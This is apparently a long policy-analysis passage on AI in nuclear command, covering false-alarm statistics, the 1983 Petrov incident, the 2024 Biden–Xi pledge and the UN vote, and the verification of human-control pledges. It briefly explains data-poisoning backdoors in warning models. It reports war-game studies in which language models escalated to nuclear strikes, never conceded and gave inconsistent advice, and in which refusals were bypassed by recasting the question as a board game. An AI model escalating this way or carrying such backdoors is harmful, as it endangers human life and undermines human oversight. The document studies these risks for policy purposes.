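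P(attack | alarm) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance of attack after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Ordinary day, detector with a tenth of the false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Ordinary day, two independent sensors agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
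| Grave crisis, one sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Grave crisis, two independent sensors agree | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

Even if the detector improved tenfold, 99 per cent of its alarms would still be false. Officers would see an alarm only about once every ten years, which might make them more inclined to believe it. In a grave crisis, a careful officer would have good reason to take the same alarm seriously, so a false alarm is most dangerous then.

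Adding a second sensor helps much more than improving the first, but only if the two fail independently. If one AI model processes both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could set off both alarms. The 99.9 per cent figure is also optimistic, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack on which to train or test the detector. Developers have to use data from missile tests and simulations, and Mennesson and Harjani add that secrecy limits how much of it anyone can share.

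### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet warning computers reported an American missile launch, then four more, and rated the information highly reliable. Relations with Washington were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the shift at a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

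Petrov explained afterwards that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He also knew that the satellite system was new and didn't trust it, and the ground radars had confirmed nothing. In later interviews he put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

Petrov used information that the software did not. A nuclear war would be very unlikely to start with only five missiles, but a false report of five is a fairly ordinary sensor error, so the alarm was much less likely to be real. A programmer could have written this reasoning into the software, but only after thinking of it in advance, and distrust of the whole system is harder to program.

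Accounts that credit Petrov alone with preventing a nuclear war overstate his role, because he had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would have had radar data and their own doubts. He helped because he knew the machine's weaknesses and was willing to contradict it. Someone who lacked either quality might not have helped, and Petrov himself thought that a colleague with purely military training might have passed the alarm on as real.

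### Trust, time and corrupted data

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. Mennesson and Harjani expect it to be worse in a crisis, when an officer is under pressure and the machine's recommendation looks more precise and neutral than a colleague's.

Soldiers may be less prone than other people to trusting AI too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people at the US Military Academy were less susceptible than the general public and had better calibrated views of AI. This is encouraging, but the participants were not facing a real missile attack. The paper also warns that senior commanders can themselves decide to adopt a flawed system, in which case the operator's good judgment may come too late. And people trained to distrust machines may ignore a correct warning.

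A shorter time to decide would make all of these problems worse. If AI lets one side plan and strike faster, the other will want to respond faster too, which would leave less time for human checks. How much this matters depends on when a country intends to fire. A government that plans to launch before the enemy's warheads land has only minutes to decide. Some Chinese experts argue that a no-first-use policy relieves the pressure, because a country that waits for the attack can keep its command system simpler (Jiang, 2025, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*). Waiting works only if enough of the country's weapons survive. China's November 2025 white paper includes early warning and rapid response among the capabilities the country is building, which suggests that Beijing doesn't want to rely entirely on waiting.

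Bad data can cause false warnings even in a system without AI. In November 1979 computers at the US warning centre in Colorado displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and saw no attack. AI adds a subtler risk called data poisoning, in which an enemy inserts misleading examples into a model's training data so that the model works normally in tests but later misclassifies one particular kind of signal. Officers could not find that error by checking the input, because the input would be genuine.

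### Fear of losing the weapons

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if every government kept it out of nuclear command. Countries hide part of their nuclear forces in submarines or on trucks so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at once. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarises, describes Chinese and Russian concern that AI will help the United States find and track mobile launchers. According to the report, even imperfect technology could weaken a government's confidence that it could retaliate, and that government might then fire early in a crisis or build more weapons beforehand.

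A 2024 paper from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that AI and better sensors might expose American submarines. It suggested that Washington explore missiles on road vehicles, the kind of launchers that the Chinese authors fear AI will find.

A cyberattack might also disable the weapons or cut them off from their commanders. Jiang reports long-standing Chinese concern about American plans to stop missiles before launch by attacking their electronics and communications. Neither side can easily prove it lacks such a tool, and revealing one would show the other side how to defend against it.

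### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot experiment on a real command system, but they can ask language models to play leaders or advisers. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models play rival leaders through entire crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a single recommendation in each of many short scenarios. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of the prompt changes the advice.

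| Experiment | Models | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Lead a nuclear-armed state, with 30 options from surrender to all-out nuclear war |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight American and Chinese models | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers | Pick one course of action from a fixed list |
| Touchent | Nine models from six companies | 30 runs per model, scenario and language | Choose the last move against an enemy that cannot retaliate |

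Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of Payne's games (20 of 21). The exception seems to have been a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once, by the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice without choosing it, because the simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one to represent accidents. These accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, so some of the tactical strikes may also have been accidental.

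None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing. Opponents stepped back after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference.

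Jensen and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result. In their crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Part of the gap comes from counting individual answers rather than whole games. Payne's games had two players and averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap is probably because the models in Payne's games were trying to win and reacted to each other's escalation.

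The models' inconsistency is more worrying for decision support. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

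Touchent found that when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a simulated nuclear strike in 40 per cent of English runs and in no Japanese runs. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent made launching attractive by telling the model that its leaders expected to win, ruling out retaliation and leaving out civilians. Touchent presented the test as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

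These percentages are not estimates of how likely a real command system is to recommend nuclear use. Payne calls his own scenarios "deliberately artificial". The models had no military staff and no radar data to check, and newer versions may behave differently. None of the three studies tested human players in the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues report that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in an earlier US–China war game, which did not include nuclear weapons. Perry World House objects more broadly that AI affects war more through the organisations that use it than through the abilities of any one model. The experiments still show that a deadline or a change of language can alter a recommendation, which is a useful warning about using AI for advice and planning. They did not test software that reads satellite data.

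### The case for using AI

Existing systems have a poor record, and better software could make them safer. A model trained on many examples of sunlight on clouds might have dismissed the 1983 alarm before it reached Petrov. A Chinese scholar cited by Saalman expects AI to make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement. The Tsinghua report adds that where governments distrust each other, better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information about what the other side is doing. It also warns that reconnaissance could expose mobile missiles, so other countries may be alarmed by the same satellites that reassure their owner.

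A less controversial use of AI is predicting which component will fail next, which can keep a radar or radio link working and doesn't require judging anyone's intentions. Mennesson and Harjani also point out that anyone who rejects all use of AI with nuclear weapons ignores the long history of automating parts of nuclear command.

The strongest argument for using AI is that it could save time. If officers need five minutes to assess a warning and software reduces this to one, the president gains four minutes. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on how the government uses those minutes. It could plan to launch four minutes earlier, or it could wait for data from a second sensor. With the illustrative numbers above, an alarm on an ordinary day has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real. If an independent radar of the same quality had a clear view and detected nothing, that chance would fall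 back to about one in a million.

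## The Biden–Xi statement of 2024 compared with the 2026 agenda

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. Their meeting was also on the sidelines of an APEC summit. Russia was not part of the agreement.

### The ban that did not come in 2023

In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, publicly suggested that the nuclear powers could agree to keep "a human in the loop" for the command and use of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

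On 11 November 2023, four days before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to agree on much more than they later did. In *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, Patrick, Magnier and Wang cited two unnamed sources who expected a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. The newspaper published its story about Shenzhen on 11 November 2026.

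Specialists doubted that the two governments would agree to a binding limit on military AI. Neither had shown any sign of accepting one, and the US ambassador to APEC told reporters before the summit not to expect an agreement on the subject, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China*. The experts it interviewed thought a promise about nuclear command was more likely, and Joe Wang, a former State Department official, called it "the lowest-hanging fruit".

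In 2023, the two presidents agreed only to hold talks on AI. The American readout (reproduced by The American Presidency Project) has one sentence on improving AI safety through talks between the two governments, and the Chinese announcement (Xinhua, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023) is equally short. Neither passage refers to weapons. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the result a "modest deliverable".

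The Post's sources were wrong about the ban, the drones and the date, but probably right that officials were discussing nuclear command. Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun by the autumn of 2023. This gives some support to the 2026 story too, since the Post's sources may again have known of real discussions but been too hopeful about how soon they would produce a text.

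### Geneva and Seoul

The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) does not mention nuclear weapons and lists no participants from the Pentagon or the Chinese military. The Japan Times (2024) nevertheless reported that about nine officials from each side stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. Both accounts may be accurate, since officials can agree on a danger without agreeing on what to do about it. According to PBS News' *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, the Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

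On 2 May a State Department official, Paul Dean, also publicly urged China and Russia to match the American statement that humans would always control nuclear weapons. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024) reported his appeal in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, and wrote that China had given no substantive answer to three other American proposals, on missile launch notifications, a crisis hotline and avoiding clashes in space. A promise about AI required less of China than any of these, because China did not have to disclose anything about its forces.

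In September 2024 nearly 100 countries sent officials to Seoul for a summit on military AI, and about 60 endorsed its "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. Its nuclear clause called for "human control and involvement for all actions" that bear on nuclear use, as quoted in GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. The blueprint was not binding, so the headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) overstates its force. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and that China had endorsed a milder document at the first summit of the series in The Hague in 2023.

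Two months later Xi accepted a promise on the same subject. Asked in Lima what had changed, Sullivan said he couldn't speak for Beijing. The wording may explain some of it, because the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul clause also covers actions leading up to it. The setting probably mattered too. In Seoul, China would have been one of some 60 governments endorsing a text built on Western language. In Lima it was one of two, and it had less reason to resist a sentence it had helped to write. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had told Breaking Defense a year earlier that China was mainly trying to counter American efforts to set the standards for military AI.

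### The sentence agreed in Lima

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". The English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same words except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it.

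The translator probably introduced that difference. In the Chinese text, which Han and Yang wrote for the state news agency, the nuclear clause comes at the end of a long sentence on AI governance whose main verb means "affirm". (The Chinese grammar also allows a slightly different reading, in which the two countries maintain an existing decision that humans control nuclear use, but the ministry's own English rules this out.)

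The two readouts differ more in the neighbouring sentences. The American one also mentions the risks of AI systems and AI safety, and says that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The first Chinese readout omits all of this. Three and a half hours later the ministry published a longer account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both passages and uses "affirmed". A reader who compared only the two main readouts would have concluded that China accepted less than it did.

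The sentence does not mention AI, so taken literally it would also apply to a launch system that used none. Readers know it concerns AI because both governments placed it in a passage about AI and Sullivan told reporters it was about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

The statement carries little legal weight. Biden and Xi signed nothing and issued no joint document, and each government recorded the point in its own readout. Sullivan called it an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think this goes too far. They argue that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and would have done so whatever the other did, so the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. That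 seems right about the policy, but the year of work that went into one sentence suggests that they also argued about the wording. If one country changed its mind, the other would have no treaty to invoke, but it would also have no particular reason to change its own policy.

Asked whether anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, Sullivan said he didn't believe so. He saw a danger that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area, and said "you need to start somewhere". He has since written that China is habitually sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals, and that talks with Washington on this subject would separate it from Russia, which had opposed similar language in international bodies. If so, China accepted a small diplomatic disadvantage to make a promise that required no military concession.

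### The sentence under Trump

Trump had already won the election when Biden met Xi. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that the next administration would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not."

The second Trump administration does not appear to have repeated or withdrawn the sentence. It is a statement of policy with no end date, so it doesn't lapse when a president leaves office, and MacCarthy and Schonander still cited it in July 2026 as a model for new US–China talks. But it doesn't bind any president, and Trump's silence doesn't show whether he considers it his policy. He could have clarified this when he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. Before the September meeting, Kimball (2026) urged the two presidents in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* to open talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems, and complained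 that the administration had failed to engage constructively with either China or Russia on nuclear matters.

The Shenzhen declaration is weak evidence of Trump's view, because the three leaders could not have jointly reaffirmed a sentence that Russia had never endorsed.

### Earlier pledges and American law

The United States had already promised more than the Lima sentence does. In 2022, at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it joined Britain and France in a pledge to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a national decision on nuclear use. "Informing" extends the promise from the leader's choice to the warnings and advice the leader receives, and "executing" extends it to the crews who carry out the order. The Lima sentence covers neither. The Pentagon's review of nuclear policy in October 2022 repeated the promise as American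 doctrine. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed in Keaten (2024), *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, that China's military had made no such pledge.

Washington found it hard to recruit other governments. It included the 2022 wording in a February 2023 draft of a political declaration on responsible military AI, but had removed it by November. According to Breaking Defense, Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said that month that many governments had welcomed the assurance but that AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion. She said Washington had removed the passage so that it would not stop governments from joining the declaration. The subject was therefore less simple than "low-hanging fruit" implies, even among countries friendly to Washington.

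In April 2023, members of Congress introduced a bill to deny federal money to any autonomous AI system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not pass. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, and the accompanying rules forbade officials to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions this prohibition as background to the Lima meeting three weeks later. In December 2024, Congress used the yearly defence act to declare it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to execute a president's nuclear decision.

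These measures differ in strength. A new president can replace a predecessor's memorandum without asking Congress. A statement of policy in an act of Congress remains until Congress changes it, but it only sets out a principle, with no penalty for ignoring it. Existing US policy was already broader than the Lima sentence, so the United States gained China's endorsement of that sentence rather than a new limit on its own conduct.

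### The United Nations vote of 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded that states keep human control and oversight over their nuclear command, control and communications systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It took note of the Lima statement, asked other states for similar declarations, and put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. The three governments were therefore due to discuss the subject in New York in the same autumn as the Shenzhen summit.

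The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine votes against came from the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

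| Text | United States | China | Russia | Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state pledge, 2022 | Joined | – | – | Joined |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited | Endorsed |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Joined | Joined | – | – |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against | Against |

The American vote probably doesn't contradict the Lima statement, even though the resolution cites that statement with approval. Britain and France voted the same way, and the resolution records their long-standing policy of human control. A government can keep humans in control and still object when the Assembly, most of whose members have no nuclear weapons, "demands" it. The resolution is also much broader than the Lima sentence because it covers whole command systems, not only the decision to fire.

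The Trump administration gave a more general reason that autumn for opposing a companion resolution on military AI as a whole. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that it objected to "creating a global governance regime" for the technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier, under Biden. The administration was explaining its vote on the companion resolution, but a government that rejects international rules for military AI in general is unlikely to have made an exception for its most secret systems.

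China's abstention fits its earlier behaviour. Zhao told Breaking Defense in 2023 that Beijing seemed reluctant to give the General Assembly a larger role in regulating military AI and preferred a Geneva expert group that decides by consensus, where any state can block a text. By abstaining, China also avoided voting against a resolution that praises China's promise.

### Russia's position

Russia says it follows the principle, for example in its statement to the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an April 2026 commentary from India's Observer Research Foundation, says that Russia, like the United States and China, stresses that AI only supports human decisions. But Russia has resisted international texts on the subject. It voted against both UN resolutions in 2025 and, according to Sullivan, opposed language like the Lima sentence in multilateral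 bodies.

Some of this resistance is about the forum. Russia voted against a 2023 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, partly because it did not want the Assembly to undercut the consensus talks in Geneva. The United States voiced much the same concern but voted in favor. Russia may also object to broad wording itself, because a promise to keep humans involved in everything that informs a nuclear decision would invite questions about Perimeter, its Soviet-era launch system. No Russian official has given that as a reason.

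In Lenta.ru's *Целесообразность темы ИИ для встречи Трампа, Путина и Си Цзиньпина оценили* (2026), Dmitry Stefanovich of IMEMO, a research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, called it inadvisable to discuss AI in critical weapons systems at the summit. He does not speak for the Russian government. Shenzhen was in some ways a better setting for Moscow than any of those it had rejected, because Russia would have had a veto over every word and would have appeared as the equal of the United States and China.

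### Three texts side by side

The comparison has to be uneven, because officials never published any wording for the AI item:

| | Lima statement, 2024 | AI item reported in November 2026 | Declaration toward Peace, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States, China | United States, China, Russia | United States, China, Russia |
| Wording | Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None published | A nuclear war must never be fought; a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation |
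| Scope | The decision only | AI in nuclear command and control, perhaps also in "critical weapons systems" and cyberattacks | Nuclear war and nuclear risks in general |
| Mention of AI | In the surrounding text | Yes | No |
| Legal form | Political statement in separate readouts | Unclear; Kommersant called the aim an agreement on controlling AI | Political declaration in one agreed text |
| Checking | None | None reported | None |

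The declaration is more formal than the Lima sentence because three leaders approved the same document, while the Lima sentence exists only in two separate readouts. The declaration has less substance on AI, but it provides for future talks, which the Lima sentence did not.

### What a three-way text would have added

If the leaders had repeated the Lima sentence in Shenzhen, the largest gain would have been Russia's signature. Moscow has described how its own forces work but has not promised other governments that it will keep to that practice. Britain and France made their pledge in 2022, so all five recognised nuclear powers would then have publicly committed to human control, though not all in the same words. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would still have made no such commitment.

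Trump would also have adopted the sentence. A promise to China made by two American presidents from opposing parties is harder for a third to drop quietly than one made by a defeated administration in its last weeks. China would no longer have stood apart from Russia on the subject, which Sullivan thought had been one of the obstacles in 2024.

Repeating the 2024 sentence would have changed little in practice, because all three governments say they already leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. Kimball points out that the nuclear powers have no agreed definition of a "human in the loop", no common rules and no means of holding one another to account. The sentence would have supplied none of these, and it would not have settled hard cases, such as software that writes the options a president chooses from.

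The earlier texts all concern how a state runs its own nuclear command. A broader agreement could have gone further by banning AI cyberattacks on other countries' nuclear command. That would have been a new kind of promise, and it would have addressed a danger that a government cannot remove by being careful with its own systems. However, the evidence that such a ban was on the agenda was weaker than for any other reported subject.

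## What a pledge of human control would forbid and whether it could be checked

In 2024 Biden and Xi accepted the phrase "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is the best guide to what a three-way pledge might have contained. Governments find the phrase easy to accept partly because they can interpret nearly every word of it differently.

### The phrase, word by word

"Human" could mean any person, or only the people with authority to use nuclear weapons. Under the first meaning, a lieutenant who fired a missile without orders would not break the pledge. Chinese usage suggests the second. Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, writes that the aim is to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, and so secure the national leadership's absolute control. Britain promises "human political control", according to the Arms Control Association,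 which presumably means control by ministers, not officers.

The two meanings of human control conflict when a lower-ranking officer has doubts. If it means human judgment throughout the system, Stanislav Petrov was a safeguard when he dismissed a Soviet missile alarm as false in 1983. If it means that only the leader decides, doubts like his are an obstacle, and a government could automate everything below the leader and call the result stronger human control.

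"Control" could mean any of three roles for a person. If a launch computer registered an attack, it could wait for an authorised person to approve a launch, a role specialists call "in the loop". It could start a ten-minute countdown and fire unless someone stopped it, which specialists call being "on the loop". Or it could fire by itself under rules written a year earlier, which would leave the person who wrote them outside the loop.

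Requiring an officer's approval and giving the officer a veto look much the same while the officer is awake and the telephone works. If the officer is dead or the line has failed, a computer that needs approval does not fire, but a computer designed to fire unless the officer vetoes it does. The Lima phrase doesn't specify which arrangement it requires. In ordinary English, a person who can stop a machine controls it, so a veto could satisfy the phrase.

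Control also depends on what the person knows, which governments have discussed for years in talks on conventional autonomous weapons. In 2024, states told the UN that an operator needs enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to limit its targets, change its mission and switch it off, according to a summary in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The nuclear powers have not explained which of these their own promises include. Russia opposes "meaningful human control" and similar terms in international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection is fair, but "human control", which Russia says it regards as an important constraint, has no agreed definition either.

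"The decision" could mean the moment when a leader says yes, or the whole process from the first satellite signal to the launch of the missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) notes that "the loop" clearly includes the choice to launch, but may or may not include assessing a warning or recommending targets. The American promise covers more than the moment of choice. In a May 2026 report for the conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Trump administration promised that people would stay involved in both "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The administration has therefore renewed the wider American policy, but it has not publicly repeated the sentence agreed with China in Lima, which does not mention a decision to stop.

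India, which is not a party to the Lima statement, used even broader wording in one respect. Its foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. That could include decisions to put forces on alert or move warheads to their missiles, neither of which counts as "use".

Even the term "nuclear weapons" can be ambiguous, because some missiles and aircraft can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Saalman points out that the United States demands "human control" for nuclear systems but only "human judgement" for conventional ones. The same aircraft could therefore come under a different standard depending on which kind of bomb it is carrying.

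### Six cases

On a narrow reading, a pledge of human control requires only that an authorised person approve any use of nuclear weapons beforehand. The broad reading used here follows the American, British and French pledge of 2022, under which people must also control the actions critical to informing the decision and carrying it out. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, goes a little further, requiring that people be able to review and override an AI system's output "even under severe time pressure".

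A machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own breaks the pledge on either reading. Su and colleagues report that no autonomous nuclear weapon system is thought to be operating, and Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make the decision. Perry World House adds that governments have not formally renounced doing so. Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Russia is reportedly developing, is a harder case because it navigates by itself. A person has made the decision if a leader orders it to attack a port, even though it may travel for a long time before it arrives, but not if the leader sends it on patrol and lets it choose when to attack.

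The second case is a system that someone switches on in a crisis and that fires if an attack kills the leaders. Its defenders could argue that the leader made a conditional decision to launch and that the machine only checks whether the condition holds. British prime ministers already make conditional decisions about nuclear weapons, in sealed letters that tell missile submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. But a commander can look for other signs that the country still exists before obeying. A machine with no crew would rely on its sensors, and a leader killed in the attack could not switch it off. The narrow reading doesn't settle whether such a machine is allowed, because that depends on whether switching it on counts as approving the launch. Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders' deaths, is allowed under the narrow reading if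 its crew really does take the final step.

In the third case, AI issues the only warning a leader sees. Lin imagines a system that turns raw data from satellites and radars into a confident recommendation to the president, with no people involved along the way. The president still decides, so this satisfies the narrow reading. It would also satisfy a promise to keep "a human in the loop" if the loop contains only the final choice. Lin calls this "hardly reassuring", since the president would know only what the machine reported. He thinks such a system would almost certainly have mistaken the American training tape of 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the data one would expect from a real attack, and someone had to look beyond that data to recognize the mistake. The broad reading forbids the arrangement because it requires people to control how the decision is informed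 as well.

In the fourth, AI ranks five strikes and the president has two minutes to choose. That allows 24 seconds for each option and no time to question the warning. Kimball worries that an algorithm will give commanders under pressure such lists. The narrow reading permits this because the president chooses. On the broad reading, much depends on who wrote the options. If officers spent months preparing and checking all five, and the software only ranks them, people have controlled most of what informs the choice. But nobody has had time to review options that the software composed that morning.

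In the fifth case, a president has already ordered a strike on an enemy's missile forces, and AI selects the targets as those forces move. The narrow reading probably allows this, although a decision to use nuclear weapons arguably has to include a decision about where. The Pentagon's usual definition of a human in the loop, which it adopted in 2012 for autonomous weapons in general, is stricter because it requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets. Lin distinguishes between targets that software proposes in peacetime, when planners have time to check them, and targets that it picks in real time, when they don't. The broad reading would allow software to propose targets in peacetime but forbid it from picking them in real time.

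The last case is AI that one state uses to break into another's nuclear command network. Neither reading covers this, because both concern how a government runs its own forces, and the 2022 pledge refers to "sovereign decisions". Yet an intruder who blinds the other side's warning system or cuts off its leader takes away the control the pledge is supposed to protect. The Asilomar principles might cover an intrusion that provoked a launch, because they forbid AI to "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause" nuclear use. But they are a proposal from specialists, and no government has to follow them.

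| Case | What a person does | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine launches alone | Nothing | Forbids | Forbids |
| A system switched on in a crisis fires if the leaders die | Sets the rules in advance | Unclear | Forbids, unless a crew can judge for itself |
| AI issues the only warning a leader sees | Approves the launch | Allows | Forbids |
| AI ranks strike options with two minutes left | Approves the launch | Allows | Forbids, unless people have reviewed the options |
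| AI selects targets for an order already given | Approves the strike but not the targets | Probably allows | Forbids, unless people approve the targets |
| AI intrudes on another state's command network | May order the intrusion | Does not cover | Does not cover |

On the narrow reading, the pledge clearly forbids only letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, which no government is known to want. It permits AI in warning and planning, where armed forces have the most use for it.

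### Whether anyone could detect a breach

An inspector would struggle to tell a computer that needs approval to act from one that acts unless vetoed. Both could be in the same room, with the same data and the same officers. The only difference might be a setting that determines what happens if the officers haven't responded when the ten minutes run out.

Past arms control relied on large objects that satellites could photograph, such as missile silos and submarines under construction. Lin observes that AI work takes place indoors, and that visits would help little because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that is actually running. A determined government could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

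Random inspections, which worked well for warheads, would not solve the problem. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forbidden program runs on one of 200 computers and that inspectors examine 20 at random on each visit. If the program stayed where it was, they would have a 41 per cent chance of reaching the right machine over five visits, which might be enough to deter some cheating. But a technician can replace software in minutes and restore it after the visit, whereas a crew can't remove extra warheads from a missile in the short time before inspectors arrive.

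A government could register a cryptographic fingerprint of its approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could then compare fingerprints to check whether the software had been changed, without reading the program itself. They would still not know what the software does or whether another copy runs elsewhere, and they would have to trust the computer that calculated the fingerprint.

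Inspectors with full access to the system could answer more questions, but no nuclear power is likely to allow it. They would learn which sensors are weak, how orders travel and how many minutes the president has to decide, and an enemy planning to disable the system would want the same information.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes a broader objection to checking any limits on AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". (The article credits the AI model Claude with writing most of the section containing this passage.) The objection is strong against trying to cap what AI can do, but weaker against a promise about who gives a launch order, because such an order also involves people and buildings.

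A government that removed its launch crews would have to change training, shift rosters and manuals, and other countries' spies might notice. Outsiders know how Perimeter works mainly because former officers described it, though they did so years after it entered service. Evidence from people and their routines is slow and patchy. It would be most useful for detecting a machine that launches alone, and nearly useless for detecting an AI system that filters a president's warnings, because adding that software would leave the same officers at the same desks. A breach of the narrow pledge is therefore easier to detect than a breach of the broad one, and also less likely.

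A government might also break a broad pledge without knowing it. A contractor's update could add automatic summaries to software that a warning centre already uses, and one of those summaries could reach the president. Domestic auditors with security clearances could find the change, but foreign inspectors never would. The Asilomar principles therefore require that civilian and military authorities be able to audit both the data and the logic of any AI that supports nuclear decisions. Auditing the logic may be hard, because even specialists generally can't follow how an advanced model reaches an answer.

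### Substitutes for inspection

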